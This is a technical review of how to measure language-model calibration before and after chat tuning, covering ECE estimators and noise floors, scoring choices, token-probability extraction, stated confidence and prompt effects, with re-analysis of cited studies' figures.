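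To compare the estimators, Roelofs and colleagues generated artificial test results from curves fitted to the results of ten image classifiers, so they knew the true calibration error. They used the root-mean-square form of the error. Equal-mass bins were consistently less biased than equal-width bins. With realistic, miscalibrated models, the sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the correction Kumar and colleagues studied, but with perfectly calibrated models, that correction was better. This complicates comparisons before and after fine-tuning, because the estimator that works better for a calibrated base model may work worse for a miscalibrated chat model.

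Bias can also change which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three such methods on each of the ten classifiers. Standard ECE agreed with their best estimate of the true error on which method left the smallest error for three classifiers, and the sweep agreed for seven. Kängsepp and colleagues instead choose the number of bins by cross-validation, which checks how well bins fitted to one part of the data predict the verdicts in another. In their benchmark on synthetic images, the sweep was slightly more accurate than cross-validation for the model's top answer, with an average error of 0.0051 against 0.0064.

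Even a good estimator needs many answers. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues found that detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 answers, and that with fewer than 500, only miscalibration above 10% can be detected reliably.

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) provides an interval for the squared calibration error. Its estimate multiplies the two errors (outcome minus confidence) in every pair of different answers in a bin, then averages the products. Chance errors in different answers are unrelated, so they cancel on average and leave the squared gap between accuracy and confidence. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, this estimate equals the one from the corrected formula above.

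The estimate varies much less for a calibrated model than for a miscalibrated one, so a single standard error doesn't work for both. Sun and colleagues therefore add a separate rule for when the interval should include zero. They assume that the test answers are independent of one another and of the training data, that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, and that confidences cover the whole possible range. Stated confidences that cluster on round numbers don't meet the last condition.

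In simulations with 100 answers, the new method's interval contained the true calibration error about as often as it should. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test answers with replacement, contained it far too rarely when the true error was small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the new method's was 0% to 8.3%. These intervals are for a single model, so comparing two checkpoints requires an interval for the difference in their calibration errors, computed by resampling the same questions for both.

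Sun and colleagues also tested the stated confidence of four chat models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU. Standard ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama 2 7B, 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, 9.0% for Qwen3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen3-14B. Only Llama 2 7B was significantly miscalibrated. The other three could still be miscalibrated, because a test of 100 questions can detect only large errors. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 7% if its answers fell evenly into five bins with accuracies near 0.8.

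Test questions need to be independent of the training data, particularly after fine-tuning. When Sun and colleagues tested an image classifier on its own training images, its estimated calibration error was close to zero, because it had learned to give those images the right label with near certainty. A checkpoint fine-tuned on the test questions can look well calibrated for the same reason.

### Top-answer and all-option scoring

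In a multiple-choice question, each option has its own confidence. Top-answer scoring counts only the confidence in the chosen option. All-option scoring counts the confidence in every option, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense did with Llama 3.1 8B. The other options can matter. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a medical system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. Top-answer scoring would ignore the 10%, but a doctor needs it to be right.

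Suppose a model always puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others. Its top option is correct 70% of the time, and each of the others is correct 10% of the time. Top-answer scoring gives an ECE of 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27. All-option scoring averages that gap with three gaps of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, which gives 0.135.

All-option ECE also depends on the number of options. With K options and probabilities that follow the same pattern, it is 2/K times top-answer ECE. The two are equal with two options, but with ten options the same overconfidence gives an all-option ECE of only 0.054. All-option scores from a four-option test and a ten-option test are therefore not comparable, even if the model's accuracy and top-answer confidence are the same on both.

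All-option scoring also removes the signed gap. The probabilities for each question add up to 1 and exactly one option is correct, so mean confidence and the share of correct options are both 1/K for any model. ECE still depends on accuracy. If the model above becomes right 85% of the time with the same probabilities, its all-option ECE falls from 0.135 to 0.06.

The choice of which answers to count also changes what AUROC measures. The model gives all its chosen answers the same confidence, so its top-answer AUROC is 0.5. Its all-option AUROC is 0.80, because the correct option usually has a higher probability than a wrong one. That figure mainly reflects how often the model picks the right option, not whether its confidence is lower when it picks a wrong one.

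The ranking of two recalibration methods can depend on how they are scored. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which temperature scaling, a one-parameter method, did better than a more flexible method on top answers but worse when the researchers scored each class separately. On a multiple-choice test, scoring by class would mean calculating an error for each letter. This can reveal that a model gives too much probability to A and too little to D, which pooling the letters can hide.

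With stated confidence, usually only the top answer can be scored. As Sun and colleagues note, the model gives a number for its own answer and none for the alternatives.

Calibration error computed from token probabilities depends on whether they are rescaled over the option letters, because a model also gives some probability to other tokens. It might put 0.45 on A and 0.05 on each of B, C and D, and spread the remaining 0.40 over words that could begin a sentence. Rescaling divides each letter's probability by the four letters' total of 0.60, so the confidence in A becomes 0.75. If every question has this pattern of probabilities and the model's top answer is right 75% of the time, top-answer ECE is 0.30 without rescaling and 0 with it.

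Suppose that chat tuning teaches the model to reply with only a letter, but leaves the relative probabilities of the four letters unchanged. Without rescaling, ECE falls from 0.30 to 0, although the model has only learned the answer format. With rescaling, ECE is 0 before and after tuning. Rescaling is the better choice for studying how the model weighs the options, but the total probability on the letters is worth reporting too. If that total is very low, the rescaled confidences describe answers that the model would rarely have given.

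### Pooling subjects

Combining subjects can hide a change in where a model is accurate. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on every question and is right 80% of the time in both medicine and law. Fine-tuning on medical questions raises its accuracy to 95% in medicine and lowers it to 65% in law, while its confidence stays at 0.8. If the test has the same number of questions from each subject, overall accuracy is still 80%, pooled ECE is still 0, and the pooled Brier score and AUROC don't change. But ECE within each subject has risen from 0 to 0.15, because the model is now underconfident in medicine and overconfident in law.

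Pooling questions across subjects also merges bins. If all subjects use the same bin edges, the pooled ECE can't be larger than the average of the subjects' ECEs, weighted by their number of questions. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model had a calibration error of 0.02 on five subjects combined but a higher error on each of the five, with the highest on virology.

Some of that difference may be noise, because a single subject has fewer questions than the pool and so a higher noise floor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make the MMLU curves uneven, but they found the same pattern in the larger samples of XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. A fair check for a fine-tuned model compares each subject's ECE, before and after fine-tuning, with the noise floor for that number of questions.

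### Forecasting the overall accuracy every time

In the ten answers, ECE fell to 0 when every confidence equalled the overall accuracy of 0.6. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count this as a weakness of ECE that the Brier score doesn't share. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

ECE can't distinguish between two perfectly calibrated models that are both right 75% of the time, even if they assign confidence differently. For example, the first might give half its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.55, while the second gives every answer 0.75.

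| | True calibration error | Expected ECE on 200 answers | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence of 0.95 or 0.55 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.148 | 0.77 |
| Confidence of 0.75 every time | 0 | 0.024 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

On 200 answers, the constant forecast has the lower expected ECE because all its answers fall in one bin, which lowers its noise floor. If fine-tuning turned the first model into the second, ECE would probably improve slightly, even though the new confidences could no longer help anyone decide which answers to check.

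## Reading confidence from token probabilities

A language model doesn't output a confidence directly. At each position in a text, it outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where z is a token's score. To get from these probabilities to the confidence in an answer, a researcher has to choose a prompt, a position in the reply and the tokens that count as each answer. Chat tuning can change the scores themselves, and it can also change how well each of these choices works.

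Tuning can raise confidence without changing any answer, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and tuning can widen these without changing which score is highest. Suppose the letters A to D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, which give A a probability of 0.61 among the four. If tuning doubles every score, A's probability rises to 0.85, but the model still picks A and accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, could undo this particular change by dividing by 2.

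Probability can be extremely concentrated on one answer. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini had a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Because these answers all have the same confidence, no later adjustment of the number can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Without the base versions of these models, it is unclear how much of this concentration comes from tuning.

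### The first token of the reply

Base models are usually tested with a question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The next token is likely to be a letter, so the researcher reads the probabilities of the four letters at that position. A chat model has learned to reply like an assistant, so its reply may open with "Sure" or a refusal. In those cases, the letter probabilities at the first position are a poor guide to the answer that follows.

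In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter at the first position with the answer the model wrote, which a separate classifier extracted from the reply. The prompt told the models to give only a single letter. On MMLU, the two answers differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and on 51.4% for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B was right 41.0% of the time by its written answers but only 34.9% by its first tokens. If its mean confidence were the same in both cases, scoring first tokens instead of written answers would make it look 6 points more overconfident.

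On opinion survey questions, stricter wording reduced the mismatch between first-token and written answers for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it. Showing the models an example of the format often increased it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter was C on about 85% of the questions, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction without an example. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers change less than first-token answers when the prompt changes, except where the two already agree.

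Researchers can skip the model's opening words by starting the assistant's reply with "Answer:" and reading the next token, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do. That token is then much more likely to be an answer letter. But the confidence is then measured on an answer that the researcher began, and a user who lets the model write its own reply may get a different answer.

### The tokens that count as each option

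Many models have two tokens for each letter, one with a space in front and one without. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. The researcher reads the probability of the token without the space if the prompt ends with a space after "Answer:", and of the token with the space if the prompt ends at the colon.

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the two on all 14,042 questions in the MMLU test set. Four of the models tested had both base and chat versions. Each cell below gives the base model first and the chat model second. The accuracies are for the letter with its space.

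| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, bare letter | ECE, letter with space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 / 68.7 | 0.026 / 0.042 | 0.005 / 0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6 / 82.6 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.012 / 0.049 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0 / 57.8 | 0.074 / 0.203 | 0.017 / 0.204 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.3 / 60.1 | 0.014 / 0.128 | 0.005 / 0.120 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rises by 0.033 from base to chat when the answer letter's token includes the leading space and by only 0.016 when it doesn't. For Gemma 3 4B, the rises are 0.186 and 0.129, respectively. Using the token without the space makes these two base models look worse calibrated but hardly affects their chat versions, so chat tuning looks less harmful. Adding the probabilities of both tokens would avoid having to choose between them. Numbering the options would also avoid this, at least for Llama 3.1, which gives the space and the digit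 separate tokens.

The last step is usually to rescale the letters' probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a chat model would almost always open its reply with "Sure", the rescaled confidence may come from letters that held only a few percent of the total probability.

### Free-text answers

A free-text answer usually takes several tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12. Chat tuning often makes answers longer, which can lower this measure even if the model's confidence in the facts is unchanged.

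Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the effect of length, but it can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose a sentence of twenty tokens gives the year of a battle, and the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the year and almost 1 to every other token. The probability of the whole sentence is 0.3, which fairly reflects the model's confidence in the year, but the geometric mean is 0.94.

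The probability of a single string can also understate a model's confidence, because many strings can express the same answer. Suppose a base model puts 0.2 on each of four ways of saying that the capital is Paris, and chat tuning moves all of that probability to one standard phrasing. The probability of that string rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although the total probability of Paris was 0.8 all along. If the model is right on 80% of such questions both before and after tuning, ECE falls from 0.6 to 0 even though the total probability of each answer hasn't changed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning and measuring the probability of the group.

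Models can favour short labels even when they choose from a fixed list. To correct for this with phrases such as "low" and "somewhat low", Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues subtract each phrase's log-probability in a neutral prompt, without the question, from its score.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining minimizes the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, the answer is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A model that always puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.76. If it put 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B instead, the loss would be 0.61, the lowest possible for these questions. As long as the model can distinguish this kind of question from others, training will push its probability for A towards 0.7.

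Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a more general version of the argument. Take all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Let m be the total probability that the model gives them and t their share of the training distribution. Now multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by a factor s, and rescale so that all probabilities still add up to 1. The average loss changes by

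−t ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)m),

and the slope of this expression at s = 1 is m − t. If the model gives these texts a total of 0.9 but they make up only 0.8 of the data, a slightly smaller s lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. At a minimum, m and t must be equal, provided the model is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment.

This is a weak form of calibration because it only matches totals above one threshold, and even a model that gives every text the same probability would pass. *Trained on Tokens* makes a stronger prediction about answers grouped by meaning. Models trained on log loss should be calibrated on questions like those in their training data if they can predict, from the question alone, how their own answers will be distributed. This covers instruction training as well as pretraining, since both normally use log loss. The prediction is heuristic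 and doesn't guarantee that any particular model will be calibrated.

Reasoning before answering should weaken the effect, because a model can't easily predict its answer before it has worked through the problem. Results in *Mind the Gap* are consistent with this. When the base version of Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step, its accuracy on MMLU rose from 63.9% to 70.1%, but its ECE rose from 0.005 to 0.038. This evidence is indirect, because *Mind the Gap* measures the probability of the letter after the reasoning, which may already have settled the answer.

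Preference training doesn't pull the model towards the true frequencies in this way. In the example with A and B, suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Preference training usually penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, which limits how far q rises. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this concentration on one option "preference collapse" in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. The theory in *Trained on Tokens* gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training, but it doesn't rule it out.

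### The GPT-4 plots

Xiao and colleagues trace the observation that preference training harms calibration to two reliability diagrams that OpenAI published in 2023, one for the base GPT-4 model and one for the chat model. OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four letters for every question, so the plots use all-option scoring. The printed ECE is 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the chat model.

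If top-answer ECE is twice as large, as in the earlier four-option example, it is about 0.15 for the chat model. OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions, the accuracy of either version on them, or the prompts, so the plots don't show how much of the change came from the new weights and how much from a new prompt format.

### Separating the tuning from the template

The first experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separates the two by comparing three conditions: the base model on the plain prompt, the tuned model on the same prompt, and the tuned model in its chat template. Each cell below lists the results in that order.

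| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 / 68.8 / 69.1 | 0.066 / 0.118 / 0.167 | 0.171 / 0.189 / 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 / 78.6 / 79.3 | 0.057 / 0.080 / 0.109 | 0.123 / 0.141 / 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 / 69.8 / 73.0 | 0.043 / 0.240 / 0.242 | 0.171 / 0.239 / 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 / 82.1 / 83.2 | 0.040 / 0.113 / 0.137 | 0.114 / 0.128 / 0.143 |
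| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 / 57.0 / 58.1 | 0.062 / 0.384 / 0.421 | 0.197 / 0.381 / 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 / 74.4 / 74.5 | 0.103 / 0.223 / 0.245 | 0.142 / 0.226 / 0.245 |

Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score all rose at both steps in all six pairs. The rise in ECE from tuning alone ranged from 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.322 for Gemma 3 4B. Tuned models also had a higher average ECE than untuned models when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them for their confidence.

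The template's share of the rise includes the effect of a small change in wording. The plain prompt introduces a multiple-choice question "(with answer)", while the templated one contains an instruction to answer the question. The base model was also not tested with the template, so the experiment can't show whether the template would raise ECE without the tuning.

The paper describes all-option scoring, but its numbers don't fit that description. Gemma 3 4B in the template was wrong on 41.9% of the questions. With all-option scoring, a wrong answer adds at most 0.5 to the average Brier score, when the model puts all its probability on one wrong option, and a right answer adds at most 0.25. The score therefore couldn't exceed 0.419 × 0.5 + 0.581 × 0.25 = 0.355, but the paper reports 0.416. With top-answer scoring, a model that is always certain has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error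 rate, here 0.419, which is very close to the reported 0.421 and 0.416. Top-answer scoring is therefore much more likely, which would mean that the share of correct answers behind each ECE differs between the three conditions.

The change in accuracy could therefore affect ECE, but higher accuracy alone would narrow an overconfident model's signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. If Llama 3.1 8B is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which gives 69.5% for the base model, 80.5% after tuning and 85.8% with the template. Had mean confidence stayed at 69.5% while accuracy rose to 68.8%, the gap would have shrunk to less than one point. Instead, tuning raised confidence by 11 points and accuracy by 6, so the wider gap has to come from higher confidence.

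The argument would fail if the base model were underconfident. An ECE of 0.066 also fits a mean confidence of 56.2%. If mean confidence had stayed there while accuracy rose to 68.8%, ECE would have been about 0.126, close to the observed 0.118. The paper doesn't report mean confidence for this experiment, but the Brier score makes underconfidence unlikely. If confidences were mostly above 0.5 and didn't change, more correct answers should have improved the Brier score, but it got worse. The template step is clearer, because accuracy rose by only 0.3 points while ECE rose by 0.049.

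### How many questions the experiment used

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't say how many questions they used. But 15 of the 18 accuracies match multiples of 1/285 to the two decimals printed, and only about 3% of arbitrary values would match. MMLU has 57 subjects, so the test probably had 285 questions, five from each subject. If so, Llama 3.1 8B gained 17 correct answers from tuning and one more from the template.

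With 285 answers spread evenly over the eight bins from 0.2 to 1, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.057 because of sampling noise. If half the answers are in the top bin and the rest are spread over the other seven, the expected ECE is about 0.047. Five of the six base models have an ECE between 0.040 and 0.066, so the experiment can't distinguish them from perfectly calibrated models. Only Gemma 3 27B, at 0.103, is clearly above the level expected from noise.

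The standard error of a rise in ECE from base to tuned is roughly 0.03, ignoring that both versions answered the same questions. The rises on the plain prompt for Llama 3.1 70B (0.022) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.051) are therefore within two standard errors of zero. The rises for Qwen3 4B and both Gemma models are far outside that range. Llama 3.1 8B's total rise of 0.100, with the template included, is also hard to attribute to chance.

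The template's average effect of 0.027 is harder to judge because it depends on how many answers changed between the two prompts. ECE rose in all six pairs, which would be unlikely if the template had no effect. But the pairs share the same questions and come from only three model families, so they are not six independent tests.

The larger test in *Mind the Gap* confirms the combined effect of chat tuning and the template. With 14,042 questions, the noise floor is below 0.01. Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B were almost exactly as accurate after tuning as before, so accuracy can't explain why Gemma's ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.204 and Mistral's from 0.005 to 0.120.

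The two papers disagree about the size of the effect, however. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, in its template, was right about 69% of the time in both, but its ECE was 0.038 in *Mind the Gap* and 0.167 in the later experiment. Sampling error on 285 questions is about 0.025, too small to explain the difference. *Mind the Gap* gave the chat models a system message, an instruction placed before the conversation, that required a fixed answer format, and its scoring may also have differed. Gemma 3 4B's ECE was 0.204 in *Mind the Gap*, about half the later 0.421. All-option scoring would roughly halve ECE for the same confidences, although *Mind the Gap* describes top-answer scoring. Doubling Llama's 0.038 gives only 0.076, so most of Llama's difference probably comes from the prompt or the choice of questions.

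## Asking the model for its confidence

Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to give an answer. A researcher can also ask the model how likely the answer is to be correct, and get a number, a phrase or a choice between "true" and "false" in reply. The researcher has to choose how to word the question, where to put it in the conversation and which answer the model should rate, and these choices can change expected calibration error (ECE) about as much as chat tuning does.

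### Percentages, verbal scales and P(True)

For a verbalized percentage, the model writes a number such as 85%, and the researcher divides it by 100. For a verbal scale, the model picks a phrase from a list, and the researcher assigns a number to each phrase. For P(True), the researcher uses the probability of the token "true" as the confidence, so the model doesn't have to write one.

P(True) reflects the model's judgement of an answer rather than the probability of generating it, so it can be high even if the model spreads its probability over many wordings of the same answer.

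Models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three models on a set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the stated confidence for wrong answers also clustered at high values.

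### Stated confidence in the chat models of 2023

Tian and colleagues compared several ways of asking five chat-tuned models for their confidence on three sets of factual questions. The table shows the ECE for GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer and probability in one reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
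| Answer first, probability in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and answer first, probability in a second reply | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Four guesses with probabilities in one reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |

Asking for the probability in a second message made ECE worse on all three tests. Reasoning before the answer made little difference. Asking for four guesses and scoring only the most probable one helped most, although the model may then settle on a different answer, so part of the gain could come from accuracy. (Tian and colleagues may have averaged squared gaps, so their values aren't necessarily comparable with those of other papers.)

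The study's best-known result is that the models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their probabilities. When models gave a single guess and their confidence in one reply, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test. For GPT-4, ECE was 0.078 using probabilities and 0.024 using stated confidence on TriviaQA, and 0.445 and 0.350 respectively on TruthfulQA. The three exceptions were Claude 1 on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and Claude 2 on SciQ.

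Many of these models didn't give users access to token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that matched the most common one. This method measures sampling consistency, so the result doesn't directly concern probabilities read from tokens. The result also doesn't show that chat tuning improved stated confidence, because none of the five models was a base model.

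More recent results on harder questions suggest the opposite. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence on the same questions. Gemma 3 4B was right 15.7% of the time. Its ECE was 0.497 from token probabilities and 0.783 from stated confidence. Question difficulty could explain much of the disagreement, so neither result establishes which measure is better in general.

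### Turning phrases into numbers

Researchers choose which number each phrase on a verbal confidence scale stands for, and that choice affects the calibration score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues space seven phrases evenly from 0 to 1, so "very high" counts as 1.0. A model that says "very high" every time and is right 85% of the time then has an ECE of 0.15, but the same replies would have an ECE of 0.05 if "very high" counted as 0.9. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by giving the model a range for each phrase, such as 0.9 to 1.0 for "almost certain".

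Tian and colleagues tried two ways of converting phrases such as "likely" into probabilities. One used the numbers that 123 people gave in a survey about the phrases, and the other used the model's accuracy with each phrase on held-out questions. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, ECE was 0.166 with the survey's numbers and 0.064 with the fitted ones. But fitting the numbers is a form of recalibration, so refitting them at every checkpoint can keep ECE low even when fine-tuning has changed how often the model is right when it says "likely".

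The scale also affects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence, using a different confidence format each time. AUROC was lower with the words "low", "medium" and "high" than with two-decimal probabilities on both maths and general reasoning tests, probably in part because three labels leave many answers tied. ECE was higher with the words on the maths tests (0.177 against 0.141) but lower on the general reasoning tests (0.241 against 0.328).

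### Replies without a usable number

Some replies contain no confidence that a program can extract. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the share of usable replies from a Mistral model ranged from 29% to 100% depending on the prompt's wording. Base models are especially likely to fail to follow a requested format, so unusable replies are a serious problem when comparing a model before and after chat tuning.

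In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five base models 3,972 questions each. They could use 97% of the replies from Qwen3.5-9B but only 16% from Llama 3 8B and 12% from Ministral 3 8B. Dropping the rest would be harmless if the models failed to follow the format at random, but they may ramble more often, or less often, on difficult questions.

Suppose a base model answers 500 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 500 hard ones with 50% accuracy, and its confidence is 0.8 throughout. Chat tuning changes neither its answers nor its confidence, but teaches it to follow the format every time. (These numbers are invented.)

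| Replies the researcher can use | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000, after tuning | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 400 easy and 100 hard, before tuning | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 100 easy and 400 hard, before tuning | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Tuning seems to raise ECE from 0.02 to 0.10 if the base model mostly formats its replies on easy questions, and to lower it from 0.22 to 0.10 if the base model mostly formats them on hard ones. Scoring both versions only on questions where the base model formatted its reply would correctly show no change, but the result would apply only to those questions.

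Filling in the missing values doesn't recover the true ECE either. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of models that also process images, replaces each missing confidence with a neutral 50% and flags it as missing. In the example where the base model mostly formats easy questions, the missing half has an accuracy of 0.58 and an assigned confidence of 0.50. ECE becomes 0.05, half its true value.

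Some replies from chat models are also discarded, sometimes because of the parser. When Kim and Kang asked for a probability from 0 to 1, their program accepted a number without a label and kept every reply from the chat version of Llama 3 8B. When they asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, they required the label "Probability:" and kept only 26% of the replies. Length limits can also cut off replies, and Ministral 3 8B's long answers to TruthfulQA often reached the 32-token limit before the model gave a probability.

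Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoid missing replies by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed completions, from "0%" to "100%", and taking the most probable one. This produces a number for every model, even one that would almost never reply with a percentage when writing freely. In that case, the number may be a poor guide to the model's normal behaviour, as when answer letters hold little of the total probability.

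### Rating all four options

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in each of the four options of MMLU questions, one option at a time. For tuned models in the chat template, the ECE of the stated percentages ranged from 0.41 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.71 for Gemma 3 4B. These values are much higher than most of those Tian and colleagues reported, but much of the difference comes from which answers the models rated.

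If a model gives 90% confidence to every answer and rates all four options, a quarter of the rated answers are true, so its ECE is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. If it rates only its own answers and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A model that always says 100% when rating all four options has an ECE of 0.75, which is close to Gemma's 0.71.

The design alone doesn't explain the high values. A well-calibrated model would lower its confidence for wrong options, and its confidences in the four options would add up to about 100%. For the six tuned models, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked.

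This design makes it unfair to compare stated percentages with the probabilities of the answer letters, because four separate percentages can all be high at once, whereas rescaling prevents this for the letter probabilities. So the lower ECEs from token probabilities in the same paper (0.11 to 0.42 for the same models) don't show that token probabilities are the better measure of confidence in a chosen answer.

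The fixed share of right answers is useful, however, for comparing a base model with its tuned version. Average ECE for stated percentages rose from 0.393 in the base models to 0.548 in the tuned models with a plain prompt and 0.608 with the chat template. The accuracy of the models' own answers can't explain this rise.

### Moving the answer to the user's turn

In a chat, the answer being rated can appear in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the same answers in each position. Confidence was higher with all three methods when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The table shows averages over six models, and its last column gives the difference in mean confidence between the two turns.

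| Method | ECE, base model | ECE, tuned, assistant's turn | ECE, tuned, user's turn | Confidence, assistant minus user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.158 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.181 |
| Verbal scale | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.268 |

Moving the answer from one turn to another can reverse the apparent effect of tuning. On the verbal scale, the tuned models have a higher ECE than the base models when the answer is in the assistant's turn and a lower one when it is in the user's. The plain prompt given to a base model has no turns, so neither version is its natural equivalent.

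The effect also varies widely by model. When confidence was given as a percentage, moving the answer changed the mean confidence of Llama 3.1 70B by 0.015 and that of Qwen3 30B by 0.354. The effect also occurs beyond multiple choice and open-weight models. On three tests with one proposed answer instead of four options, the average differences ranged from 0.075 to 0.196. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the differences were 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 for the three methods, in the table's order.

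Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model is more confident in an answer because the answer appears to be its own. The direction of the effect counts against flattery as the main explanation, since a model that flattered users would be more confident in the users' answers. But on MMLU, the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, including the three that the model wouldn't have chosen. The wording also changes from "your answer" to "the answer", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the turn from the effect of the wording.

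The paper recommends putting the answer in the user's turn to improve calibration. On MMLU, almost anything that lowers confidence would improve ECE, because three quarters of the rated answers are wrong. When confidence was given as a percentage, it fell by 0.181 and ECE fell by 0.179, as expected if confidence dropped for right and wrong options alike. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the tuned models also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

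### Changing the prompt around a fixed answer

Kim and Kang tested how much the comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities depends on the prompt. They ran five chat models on each of four question sets. Each model first answered the question and stated the probability that its answer was correct. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities.

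The average token-probability confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Average ECE was almost the same, at 0.309 and 0.308, but the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

The prompt also changed how token probabilities ranked the answers. Their average AUROC rose from 0.568 with the bare question to 0.757 with the original prompt, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, while one who used the original prompt would usually conclude that token probabilities do. The prompt changed which measure had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations.

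The largest part of the shift came with the instruction to give only a short guess, not with the request for a probability. On multiple-choice questions, where both prompts asked for a single letter, the shift was small for four of the five models.

The effect was also weaker in base models. Token-probability AUROC rose in 9 of 20 combinations for the base models and in all 20 for the chat models, although the base results cover only the replies that Kim and Kang could use. The same prompt can therefore affect a base model and its chat version differently, so using it for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

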